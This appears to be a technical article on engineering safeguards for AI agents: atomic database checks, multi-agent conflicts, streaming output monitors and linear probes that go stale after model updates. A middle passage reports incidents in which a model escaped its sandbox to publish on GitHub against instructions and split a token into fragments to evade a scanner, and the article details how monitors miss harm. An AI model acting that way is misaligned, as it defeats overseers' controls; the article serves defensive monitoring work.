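An agent using someone else's website can shorten the gap between checking information and acting on it, but can't close it. The shop's assistant can close it because it writes to the shop's own database, which can check the information and write the change in one atomic operation.

Suppose a customer asks the assistant to buy the last coffee machine if it costs £150 or less. The assistant reads the product's record, which gives a price of £140, a stock of one and the version number 17. The database raises the version number whenever someone edits the record. While the model is planning, an employee raises the price to £160. An ordinary purchase request would still go through, at a price above the customer's limit.

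With a version-checked write, the assistant's request to sell the machine succeeds only if the record is still at version 17. The record is now at version 18, so the database rejects the request and the assistant has to read the record again. The same would happen if someone had only corrected a typo. To avoid that, the request can instead state the conditions that matter, here a price of at most £150 and a stock of at least one. A corrected typo then wouldn't block the sale, but neither would any problem the conditions leave out.

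| Change while the assistant plans | Version check | Condition check |
|---|---|---|
| The price rises to £160 | Refuses, correctly | Refuses, correctly |
| Someone corrects a typo in the record | Refuses unnecessarily | Sells, correctly |
| The shop marks the machine as recalled in the record | Refuses, correctly | Sells by mistake |
| A separate record shows that the shop has stopped delivering to the customer's area | Sells by mistake | Sells by mistake |

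In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a database test with sixteen operations, such as restarting a job or granting someone access. They introduced 1,600 harmful and 1,600 harmless changes just before the write. Both kinds of check stopped every harmful write. After the harmless changes, the version check blocked 80% of the actions and the condition check blocked none. A version check blocks any action whose record has just been edited, and the test was designed so that four-fifths of the harmless changes edited the record itself. A shop's own rate would depend on how often staff edit its records for unrelated reasons.

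The researchers then tried five problems that their conditions did not mention. The condition check missed all five. The version check stopped the three that changed the record but missed the two in other tables, such as a shared quota that had run out. For one of those two, adding the other table to the condition was not enough if both changes happened at once. The two writers also had to lock the same record so that they took turns, which raised the operation's typical time from 2.1 to 2.3 milliseconds.

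The same study tested a separate check followed by an ordinary write, which is how the browser check works. When the researchers placed a harmful change in the short gap between the check and the write, the check failed every time. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts with this check ended in an unsafe write in any setting, compared with 66% of attempts without any check in one of those settings. A separate check therefore protects well against accidents, but an atomic one is worth having for payments or changes that someone might time deliberately.

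The software around the model should store the version number, because models can copy it incorrectly. In 43.7% of its requests, Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had seen. If the wrong number happened to match the record's new version, the database accepted a request it should have refused. Across three models, this made 4.9% of decisions unsafe. When the software supplied the number it recorded during the read, no decisions were unsafe.

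A refusal should also give the reason. When Zheng and colleagues told agents only that the version had changed and gave them a possibly outdated copy of the record, the agents tried the unsafe action again in 48.2% of cases. Adding the current record reduced this to 26.6%. Naming the failed condition and the value that caused the failure reduced it to 1.6%. The shop's database should therefore return "price is now £160, limit is £150" rather than "version conflict". All the models in this experiment were small, so larger ones may cope better with a vague message.

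### Locks, reservations and safe repeats

A lock prevents the change instead of detecting it. While the assistant holds a lock on the coffee machine's record, staff have to wait to change the price. This is practical if the database holds the lock only while it checks the record and writes, which took about half a millisecond in Zheng and colleagues' tests. Holding the lock while the model plans would block staff for ten seconds, and holding it until the customer confirms could block them for hours.

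A short-lived reservation is a lock that expires. The shop sets the machine aside at £140 for ten minutes, and if the customer does not reply in that time, it goes back on sale automatically. Other customers cannot buy it in the meantime, so the shop may lose a sale. When the shop takes payment, it must also check that the reservation is still valid, just as it would check a human approval that can expire.

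An operation is idempotent if performing it twice has the same effect as performing it once. Setting the stock to zero is idempotent, but subtracting one from it is not. If the connection drops after the assistant sends a payment, the assistant cannot tell whether the payment went through, and a retry could charge twice. The assistant can make the payment safe to repeat by attaching a unique key and reusing that key when it retries. If the payment service has already processed the key, it returns the earlier receipt instead of charging again.

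The complete purchase then works like this:

1. At 14:00:00 the assistant reads the record, and the model plans for ten seconds.
2. At 14:00:10 the assistant asks for a ten-minute reservation on condition that the price is at most £150 and the machine is in stock. The database checks this and reserves the machine at £140 in one operation.
3. At 14:04 the customer confirms. The database checks that the reservation has not expired and marks it as "payment in progress", again in one operation, so it cannot lapse during the payment.
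4. The assistant sends the payment with the key "order 5521", and the connection drops.
5. The assistant sends the payment again with the same key and receives the receipt for the first one.

If the price had risen to £160 at 14:00:06, the database would have refused the reservation. A rise at 14:02 would not have affected this customer, because the shop had already promised the machine at £140. But the key does not catch every duplicate. If a member of staff had also placed the order by hand, that payment would have had a different key and the customer would have paid twice. Zheng and colleagues found a similar weakness when they labelled completed actions. The check missed actions that someone else had completed without adding the label.

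### Several agents working on the same data

When several agents share files or records, one agent's changes can make what another has read out of date. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two agents that open the same program file. One speeds up a function while the other fixes a bug elsewhere in the file. Each then saves the whole file, so the later save erases the other agent's work. A model may plan for minutes while a tool finishes in milliseconds, which leaves plenty of time for such conflicts to arise.

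*S-Bus* (2026) defines this kind of conflict as two agents reading the same version of a file and both saving changes, the second without rereading the file after the first save. A version check on the file prevents this conflict by rejecting the second save. But agents can also interfere with each other when they write to different places.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a live Kubernetes cluster, a system that runs many services across a group of machines. A faulty update had left three services running the wrong software. Agent A had to repair every affected service, while Agent B had to make a trial copy of one of them. Agent A listed the services before the copy existed, and Agent B made the copy before Agent A repaired the original. Both reported success, but the copy still had the fault. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy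 would have ended up with the right software. The agents never wrote to the same object, so a version check on what each one wrote would have found no conflict.

The system would have had to check what the agents read. Many systems record only some of an agent's reads, and Lyu and colleagues note that S-Bus could not detect 74% of reads in one of its own tests. A system may also skip the check for an agent that writes nothing. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), one agent read the first version of a ticket and passed that version on after another agent had updated the ticket. The system did not catch this because it checked an agent's reads only when the agent wrote something.

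Lyu and colleagues compared several ways of coordinating agents on ten pairs of tasks chosen to produce conflicts. With no coordination, 13% of trials ended correctly. The table shows the times for the trial-copy case and the average speed across all ten pairs.

| Method | Time, trial-copy case | Correct in that case | Average speed compared with taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Yes | 1.0× |
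| No coordination | 31.8 s | No | About 1.5× |
| Locks held until the task is finished | 53.1 s | Yes | 1.04× |
| Check at the end and restart after a conflict | 63.7 s | Yes | 0.93× |
| Notify the affected agent (CoAgent) | 32.8 s | Yes | 1.4× |

Locks saved almost no time because agents read widely before they write. Each agent soon held a lock that the other needed, and the system had to restart one of them an average of 0.81 times per trial. Checking for conflicts at the end caused 0.95 restarts per trial and used 83% more tokens than running the agents in turn. The study of ticket-handling agents found similar waste in an editing task, where both methods discarded the reviewer's work in every session after the model had written it. Running one agent at a time is therefore a reasonable choice for short tasks that are likely to conflict.

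CoAgent puts the agents in a fixed order when they start. If an agent changes something that an agent later in the order has already read, the system notifies the later agent, whose model decides what to redo. In the trial-copy case, Agent B corrected the software setting and kept the rest of its work. In five of 100 trials, the notified agent misjudged whether the change mattered to its task.

CoAgent also needs a way to undo writes that happen in the wrong order, so each tool prepares a reverse action before it changes anything. Payments and emails can't be undone this way, so CoAgent holds them until every agent earlier in the order has finished. Agents paying the shop's refunds would therefore still have to wait for one another at that step.

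## Monitors that are slower than the output they check

A payment may have to wait for a monitor as well as for other agents. A blocking monitor makes every customer wait for every check, even though most conversations are harmless. An asynchronous monitor avoids the wait but lets some output through before the check finishes. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces 25 tokens, or a sentence or two, during a half-second check.

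For text, developers can hide most of the wait by checking a reply in pieces while the model is still writing it.

### Checking each token, each sentence or the full reply

Smaller pieces reach the monitor sooner, but each gives it less to judge, and the full reply requires more checks. The table compares three piece sizes for a reply of 160 tokens in 16 sentences.

| Check after | What the monitor can read | Checks per reply | Unchecked text when a check starts |
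|---|---|---|---|
| Each token | The reply so far, often cut off in mid-phrase | 160 | 1 token |
| Each sentence | The reply so far, up to the end of a sentence | 16 | About 10 tokens |
| The full reply | Everything | 1 | 160 tokens |

A blocking monitor holds back the text in the last column. With an asynchronous monitor, the user can already see it.

Monitors trained on complete replies often misjudge fragments. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful replies. The model passed 93% of harmless replies when it read them whole, but 63% when it judged the unfinished text after every token.

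Training on unfinished replies largely solves this. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on 7,000 full conversations and 49,000 partial ones. Adding the partial conversations raised the share of unsafe replies the monitor caught within two sentences from 61% to 89% on WildGuardTest, a public test set.

### Writing the next sentence during the check

SentGuard uses a buffer that keeps the display about one sentence behind the model. When the model finishes a sentence, the system holds it back and sends the reply so far to the monitor while the model writes the next sentence. If the monitor passes the text, the held sentence appears on the screen. Otherwise the system stops the model, and the user never sees that sentence. Yu and colleagues call this design asynchronous because the model keeps writing during each check. But no text appears until the monitor has passed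 it, so SentGuard is a blocking monitor.

They estimate the time to deliver a full reply from the number of tokens N, the number of sentences M, the writing speed v in tokens per second, and the time D for one check:

- Check the full reply once: N/v + D
- Stop writing during each sentence's check: N/v + M × D
- Use the buffer: N/v + (M − 1) × Δ + D, where Δ = max(0, D − (N/M)/v)

Δ is how long a check keeps running after the model has written the next sentence, or zero if the check finishes first. The final D remains because the model has nothing left to write during the last check.

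At an assumed 50 tokens a second, the 160 tokens take 3.2 seconds to write, or 200 milliseconds per sentence. SentGuard's average check takes 36 milliseconds. The table also shows a slower monitor that takes 500 milliseconds. The times to first text exclude the time the model takes to read the question.

| Method | First text, 36 ms check | Full reply, 36 ms check | First text, 500 ms check | Full reply, 500 ms check |
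|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous monitor | 0.02 s | 3.20 s | 0.02 s | 3.20 s |
| Check the full reply once | 3.24 s | 3.24 s | 3.70 s | 3.70 s |
| Stop writing during each check | 0.24 s | 3.78 s | 0.70 s | 11.20 s |
| Use the buffer | 0.24 s | 3.24 s | 0.70 s | 8.20 s |

With the fast check, the buffer shows the first sentence after a quarter of a second, and the full reply arrives as soon as it would with a single check at the end. With the slow check, the user can start reading three seconds earlier than with a single check, but each of the first 15 checks adds 0.3 seconds, so the end of the reply arrives 4.5 seconds later.

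A slow monitor should therefore check longer pieces. If each piece has at least D × v tokens, here 25, the only added delay is the last check. With five pieces of 32 tokens, the first text would appear after 1.14 seconds and the full reply after 3.7, assuming that longer pieces take no longer to check. Instead of using longer pieces, the system could run up to three checks at once on separate hardware, since a check doesn't depend on the previous verdict. The first text would then appear after 0.7 seconds, and the full reply would still take 3.7.

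The buffer hides the time the checks take, but the system still has to run them. If each of the 16 checks reads the reply from the beginning, the monitor processes 1,360 tokens instead of 160. Saving its processed form of the earlier text would avoid much of this repeated work. Yu and colleagues calculated their delays by replaying finished replies at fixed speeds, so a busy service with queues and network delays would probably be slower.

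Across five test sets, SentGuard detected 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. On the same sets, Qwen3Guard-Stream, a monitor that judges each token, averaged about 70% and 9%. SentGuard's "sentences" are short because the software also ends one at every comma. The two-sentence count starts at the beginning of the reply, so the 90.5% does not show how soon the monitor reacts after harmful content appears.

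The false-positive rate was about one harmless reply in 13, ranging from 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF. That rate would be hard to accept in a shop, but ordinary questions about products such as kettles should cause far fewer false alarms, because these test sets concentrate on dangerous subjects. The tests also counted a verdict of "uncertain" as unsafe. A shop could let uncertain sentences through, but it would then catch some harmful replies later or not at all.

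### Stopping after several harmful words

A monitor that classifies every token has many chances to make a mistake. For example, the word "kill" might trigger it in a harmless reply about closing a computer program. Li and colleagues therefore stop a reply only after the monitor has marked k tokens as harmful. As k rose from 1 to 10, the share of flagged replies that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful replies caught fell from about 99% to 91%.

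The paper's main results use k = 4. The largest version of the monitor caught 97.2% of harmful replies, and 97.1% of the replies it flagged were harmful. It matched or beat the paper's own monitors trained to read complete replies of the same kind, except that one of those was slightly more accurate overall.

On average, the monitor stopped a harmful reply after processing 18% of it. Harmful replies in the dataset average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. Without a buffer, the user could read all 75, although many might be harmless. The rule also guarantees some exposure, because the monitor stops a reply only when it marks a fourth token.

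The count covers the whole reply and never resets, so wrong marks could add up in long replies. Suppose the monitor wrongly marks one harmless token in 500, at random. With k = 4, it would stop only about 0.03% of harmless replies of 160 tokens, but 57% of those of 2,000 tokens. Real mistakes tend to cluster around particular subjects, so these figures are only a guide, but a team that chooses k on short replies should test it again on long ones. Requiring consecutive marks reduces the problem. At the same error rate, two wrong marks in a row would occur in only about 0.8% of the long replies.

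### Predicting where a reply is heading

A reply that begins "To get into the account without the password, first" contains no harmful instructions yet, but most ways of finishing the sentence would add them. A monitor trained to find where a reply becomes harmful should let this opening through. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) instead built StreamGuard to estimate how harmful the finished reply is likely to be.

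To create StreamGuard's training data, four language models each write four continuations of the same opening. A safety model scores each completed reply from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful, and StreamGuard learns to predict the average of the 16 scores. If 12 replies score 1 and four score 0, the target is 0.75. Once trained, StreamGuard predicts this number from the text so far, without generating continuations while the user waits. The system stops a reply after two consecutive unsafe predictions.

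Kavumba and colleagues tested it on 813 harmful replies in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm began. A detection counted as on time if it came by the end of that sentence.

| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, 8 billion parameters | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion parameters | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4 billion parameters | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% |

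StreamGuard's advantage comes from missing fewer harmful replies. The test counts a detection as on time even if it comes at the end of the harmful sentence, so it does not establish that StreamGuard warns before harmful text appears. StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless replies that resembled harmful ones, compared with 4.6% for the Qwen3Guard model of the same size. Training on the highest of the 16 scores instead of their average raised on-time detection to 95.1% but also raised the false-positive rate to 6.8%.

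StreamGuard's checks take 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds, depending on its size. If the system shows text without waiting for them, Kavumba and colleagues estimate the number of extra tokens a user sees before a verdict takes effect as

max(0, ⌈r/g⌉ − 1)

where r is the time for one check, g is the time the model takes to write a token, and the brackets mean rounding up. Llama 3 8B wrote a token every 9.8 milliseconds, so even the slowest StreamGuard check finished before the next token on average. At 50 tokens a second, or 20 milliseconds each, a 36-millisecond check would let one extra token through and a 500-millisecond check 24.

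This estimate assumes that the monitor has no backlog. If it checks tokens one at a time and takes 36 milliseconds for each, it falls 16 milliseconds further behind with every token. Its verdict on the 50th token would arrive after 1.82 seconds, when the model had written 91 tokens, so the user would see 41 extra tokens instead of one. A monitor that cannot keep up should read all the waiting tokens in a single check.

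### Holding the steps that cannot be undone

When a monitor flags text late, the system can still stop the rest of the reply, but a late flag cannot undo a refund that an agent has already issued. Waiting for a check before every step makes an agent's tasks take much longer, though, and many steps do no lasting damage if they are wrong.

Suppose the shop's assistant handles a refund in six steps. It reads the message, looks up the order, reads the policy, drafts a reply, pays the refund and sends an email. The monitor takes two seconds to check each step, and the model plans for four seconds before each step. Waiting for all six checks would add 12 seconds. If only the payment and the email wait for their checks, the delay is four seconds, because the monitor can check the other steps while the model plans.

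The payment should also wait for the monitor's verdicts on the earlier steps. If the monitor detects hidden instructions to the assistant in the customer's message, the refund may be fraudulent even though the amount is within the limit. The database should check the price, stock or refund conditions after the monitor's verdict, because checking them before would add the wait to the time between the check and the payment.

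The shop needs a list of the tools whose actions must wait, which is hard to draw up. Deleting a file is reversible if a recent backup exists, while publishing something is usually irreversible, even if the post can be deleted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which a model worked on NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the model instead followed the contest rules, which called for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It broke out of its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to prevent outside access, and published its method. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

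Restricting a list of known dangerous tools would not have been enough here, because the model reached GitHub by a route that the sandbox was supposed to block. In its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI writes that safeguards must "rapidly detect and contain" harmful misaligned actions as a second layer of defence behind the model's own training. Doing so requires a monitor that can interrupt the agent between steps, as well as restrictions on known dangerous tools.

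### Harm that emerges over many steps

In another of OpenAI's examples, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the computer that ran an evaluation. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran, so the complete token never appeared in the text the scanner searched. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it did this to get past the scanner.

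A monitor that checks each action separately could pass every one of these steps, because splitting and joining strings are ordinary programming. The purpose becomes clear only when a monitor reads the refusal together with what the model did next.

A monitoring window is the amount of an agent's history that a monitor reads in one check. A longer window makes such patterns visible but requires the monitor to read more tokens. The table shows how many tokens the monitor reads for an agent that takes 200 actions of 500 tokens each, if it rereads its whole window at every check.

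| Window | When the monitor checks | Tokens read in total |
|---|---|---|
| Latest action | After every action | 100,000 |
| Last 20 actions | After every action | 1.9 million |
| Whole history | After every action | 10 million |
| Whole history | After every 20 actions | 550,000 |

Checking the whole history every 20 actions takes little compute, but the agent could take a harmful action just after one check and then take 19 more actions before the next. A team can combine this with a quick check of each irreversible action. The quick check would stop an obviously excessive refund, while the slower one could detect a series of small refunds to the same account.

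A slow monitor can still prevent harm that takes a long time to develop. The model in the NanoGPT test spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, so a monitor that took five minutes to read its history could have paused it well before it published anything. The same monitor would be too slow to stop a single mistaken payment.

OpenAI suspended access to the model after these incidents and built a monitor that reads the whole history as it grows. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. The pause is easy to reverse, but a session stopped overnight may have to wait until someone looks at it. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks and showed users more of what the model had done.

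OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. It did not publish a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, and the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in each replay. One of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop. The low rating is explained by the command timing out before it did any damage, but a similar command might not time out.

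OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the first several weeks after it restored limited access. It made the first version of the safeguards deliberately strict and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

### The computing cost of deployed monitors

Monitoring can use a lot of computing even when users notice no delay. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first published classifiers against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. One classifier checked the user's input and another checked the model's output. Together they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations.

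*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the system that replaced this design. The new system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and adds 3.5%. While the model writes, a linear probe uses a simple formula to score every exchange from the model's internal activations. The model has already computed these activations, so the probe needs very little extra computing. Only exchanges the probe flags go to a separate classifier, built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system refused 0.05% of requests.

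The arithmetic explains most of the saving. If the probe costs c₁, the classifier costs c₂ and the probe flags a share f of the traffic, the total is

c₁ + f × c₂

With invented compute figures of 0.5% for the probe and 20% for the classifier, and one exchange in ten flagged, the total is 2.5%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports similar findings from earlier research, in which a probe followed by a language model kept most of the language model's performance while using little more compute than the probe alone.

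The time saved depends on how many texts the first stage passes on. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested a series of small classifiers that passed a text to the next stage if its score was close to the threshold. For toxic language, where the threshold was 0.15, widening the range of scores that were passed on from 0.10–0.20 to 0.00–0.30 sent most texts to the slowest stage and raised the average time from 59 to 75 milliseconds. For the other four kinds of text, the wider range hardly changed accuracy.

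*Exstill* (2026) points out that the more compute-intensive classifier also cannot catch anything the probe fails to flag. A team should therefore set the probe's threshold low enough that it sends many harmless exchanges to the classifier, and may have to retrain the probe when the model changes.

*Exstill* also cites an Anthropic estimate that a probe-based system on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic costs roughly 1% as much as running the model itself. The 3.5% figure is also relative to the cost of running the guarded model, so the lower percentage does not necessarily mean that monitoring costs less. The same monitor takes up a smaller share when it guards a more expensive model.

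Monitors that reason about what they read use more compute. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI's Safety Reasoner uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content to assess, and OpenAI sometimes runs it asynchronously to keep response times low. OpenAI monitors for misaligned behaviour in all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost", but does not give a figure. The percentages for Anthropic's classifiers are a poor guide to how much compute this takes, because those classifiers check individual exchanges, while a monitor for agents may have to read hours of work.

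## Monitors that fall behind changes in the model or the rules

A monitor can respond in milliseconds and still be wrong because its developers built it for an earlier version of the model or the rules. Linear probes are especially vulnerable to model changes because they read the model's internal activations instead of its text. A probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and flags the text if the total reaches a threshold. Developers fit the weights using labelled examples run through one version of the model. If the model changes and the probe doesn't, the probe applies its old weights to activations that may now represent something else. Searching an old index with embeddings from a new model causes the same kind of version mismatch.

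Suppose that in the old model the average harmful text lies 3 units from the average harmless one, along the direction the probe measures. The scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An update then rotates the line between the two averages by an angle θ. The averages are still 3 units apart, but the old probe now measures a distance of only 3 × cos θ, which is 2.6 units at 30°, 1.5 at 60° and 0 at 90°. A new probe trained on the updated model would measure the full 3 units.

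Researchers usually measure the monitor's decline with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the example, AUC is 0.98 before the update, 0.97 after a turn of 30°, 0.86 after 60° and 0.5 after 90°.

### Which updates damage a probe

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open-weight chat models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, then tested the same probes after twelve kinds of update. The updates included quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. They also included LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. A developer can keep the adapter separate or merge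 it into the model. QLoRA trains an adapter on top of a quantized model. Duan counted a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more as a large drop.

| Update | Results | Median change in AUC | Large drops | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

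Unlike fine-tuning, quantization is meant to preserve the model's outputs, and it apparently leaves most activations nearly unchanged.

The frequency of large drops also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all the updates, large drops occurred in 57% of results for probes for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations, and 8% for requests the model should refuse. Some of the fine-tuning deliberately changed how the models handle personal information, which may partly explain the 57%. But some of it also retrained refusals, and the refusal probes rarely had large drops, so retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the probe that monitors it.

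The 2,520 results are not fully independent. They come from 21 updated models, each tested with four monitors at six layers of the network, using five probes trained on overlapping samples. The merged and separate adapters are the same, so the fine-tuning results rest on only eight trained adapters.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found much less damage. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models, which had no chat training, and applied them unchanged to eight chat and reasoning models built from those bases. The direction between safe and unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35° in the later models. AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the kind of prompts used for training, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources. This fits the geometry, since a 35° turn would lower the AUC in the example above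 by only about 0.02.

The choice of layer probably explains part of the disagreement. Tsatsos picked layers where safe and unsafe prompts separated well, while Duan used the same six layers throughout. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes for harmful prompts on 16 updates between public models. No AUC changed by more than 0.006 at the layer that had worked best before the update, but AUC fell by as much as 0.106 at other layers. A team that chooses its layer carefully may see large drops less often than Duan's 43%, at least for harmful requests. Neither Tsatsos nor Shire and Kim tested probes for personal information, the ones that failed most often in Duan's experiment.

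### Repairing a probe without new labels

Duan trained new probes on the updated models, and these recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in the 42 cases checked. The updated models still encoded the distinction between the two kinds of text, but the old probes' weights no longer matched how they encoded it.

This makes a repair possible without anyone labelling new examples. The team runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and saves the activations in pairs. It then fits a map A that makes

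A × new activations ≈ old activations

and places the map between the new model and the old probe. The method resembles the adapter that translates question embeddings for an old search index. The team has to fit the map while it can still run the old model, or save the old activations beforehand.

In a test of 216 cases, 111 were stale enough to need repair, and realignment repaired all of them. A repair counted if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought it above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the scores exceeded it. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs made the probes worse, so the improvement came from matching each prompt with itself.

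Duan also built a predictor that ranks probes by their risk of failure before anyone tests the updated model. It clearly beat simple averages for unfamiliar kinds of update, but only slightly beat them for a model it had not seen. A team could use the predictor to decide which probes to check first, but would still have to check them.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

AUC depends only on how the scores rank, so it stays the same if an update raises every score by the same amount, even though more texts then cross the threshold. In the earlier example, a threshold 2.33 units above the average score for harmless texts flags 1% of them. The table shows the effect of an update that moves all the scores by one unit.

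| Change in every score | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Up by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.98 |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |

Shire and Kim found both failures in released models. Between the base model Mistral-7B v0.1 and its chat version, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.0% to 15.1%, while AUC fell by less than 0.006. At another layer, the share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions flagged, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", rose from 5% to 48%. In the next version of the chat model, scores moved the other way, and detection of harmful prompts fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. Again, AUC barely changed. Missed detections are more dangerous than false alarms because customers complain about false alarms but not about harmful prompts the monitor misses.

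The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases Shire and Kim tested, and at least halved in one. None of the 18 counted as stale under Duan's criteria, which use only AUC. Most of the increases came from turning base models into chat models, which few companies do to a model that already has a working monitor. Of the eight updates from one chat-trained version to another, two changed the share by this much: Llama 3 to 3.1, where false alarms rose about 2.3-fold, and the Mistral update that halved detection.

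A simple check for this is to run a saved set of harmless prompts through the new model and count how many reach the old threshold. Across 156 results at different layers, this count identified 94% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for the AUC criteria. It raised an unnecessary alarm in 11% of the other cases.

The team repairs the threshold by setting it again from the new scores. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the new threshold sits near the tenth-highest score. Resetting the threshold returned the false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine cases in the first part of the study. It does not restore detection. In the Mistral case with 15.1% false alarms, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% with the new threshold.

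Realignment alone is not enough either. When Shire and Kim tried it with a flexible linear map, the false-alarm rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a map that only rotates the activations, it was off by that much in 13 of 27. A probe that has passed Duan's repair test may still need a new threshold.

### Measuring activations against fixed examples

Instead of repairing a probe after each update, developers can train it on measurements that change less. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, choose a set of example texts called anchors and describe each new text by how far its activations lie from those of every anchor. The distance is the angle between the two lists of activations u and v:

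angle = arccos( u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. The version that worked best combines activations from several layers, so nobody has to choose a single layer.

They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests, using 256 or 512 examples, and compared the probes before and after.

| Model | Fall in AUC, ordinary probe | Fall in AUC, anchored probe |
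|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080–0.098 | 0.033–0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048–0.081 | 0.001–0.012 |

The anchored probes clearly lasted better, but it isn't obvious why. Combining layers seems to matter more than keeping the angles between the anchors and the new texts the same. On the 7B model, anchored probes that used one layer at a time lost more AUC than ordinary probes in all four comparisons. The angles could stay the same if an update moved the anchors and the new texts together, but that would require running the anchors through the updated model. In these tests, Bakker and Louizos kept the anchors' original activations. Recomputing them brought no consistent improvement and sometimes made the probes worse.

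An anchored probe can also transfer to a different model. Probes trained to reproduce a text classifier's safety verdicts kept 85% of their above-chance AUC when Bakker and Louizos applied them to another model. But transferred probes that predict whether a maths answer will be correct scored only 0.52 on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. A team therefore needs labelled examples from the new model to check that a transferred probe still works.

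All these experiments used open-weight models, mostly with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Anthropic guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a probe, but only Anthropic can read that model's activations. None of these studies measures how quickly probes on large closed models go stale or whether realignment repairs them. Companies with closed models also train on far more than a few hundred examples between versions. If the new version has activations of a different length, the old probe cannot run, so the failure is obvious.

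### Text classifiers, prompts and old test results

A classifier that reads text gives the same verdict on the same text whichever model wrote it, so it is easier to keep through an update. But the texts may change, because a new version might phrase refusals differently or accept much longer documents. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* found that length alone can make a monitor fail. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, standard probes trained on short inputs missed 99% of attacks in long ones.

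Replacing the classifier causes its own problems. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers tested, but their confidence scores were less reliable. A rule such as "block above 0.9" can therefore block a different share of replies when the classifier changes, even if the new one is better. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that newer versions of some safety classifiers flag more requests for misinformation. The list of categories may change too. *Defensive M2S* (2026) says that the first Llama Guard had six categories of harm and that later versions support a different standard list. If the shop's software sends anything flagged "category 4" to a particular member of staff, its category list needs to be updated along with the classifier.

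A prompt tested on one version of a model may also not work as intended on the next. *CapTrack* (2026) finds that further training can change what a model knows, its default preferences and how well it follows required formats. Suppose the shop's prompt tells the assistant to put the refund amount on the last line, where the monitor looks for it. If a new version adds a polite closing sentence after it, the monitor finds no amount and may let the payment through.

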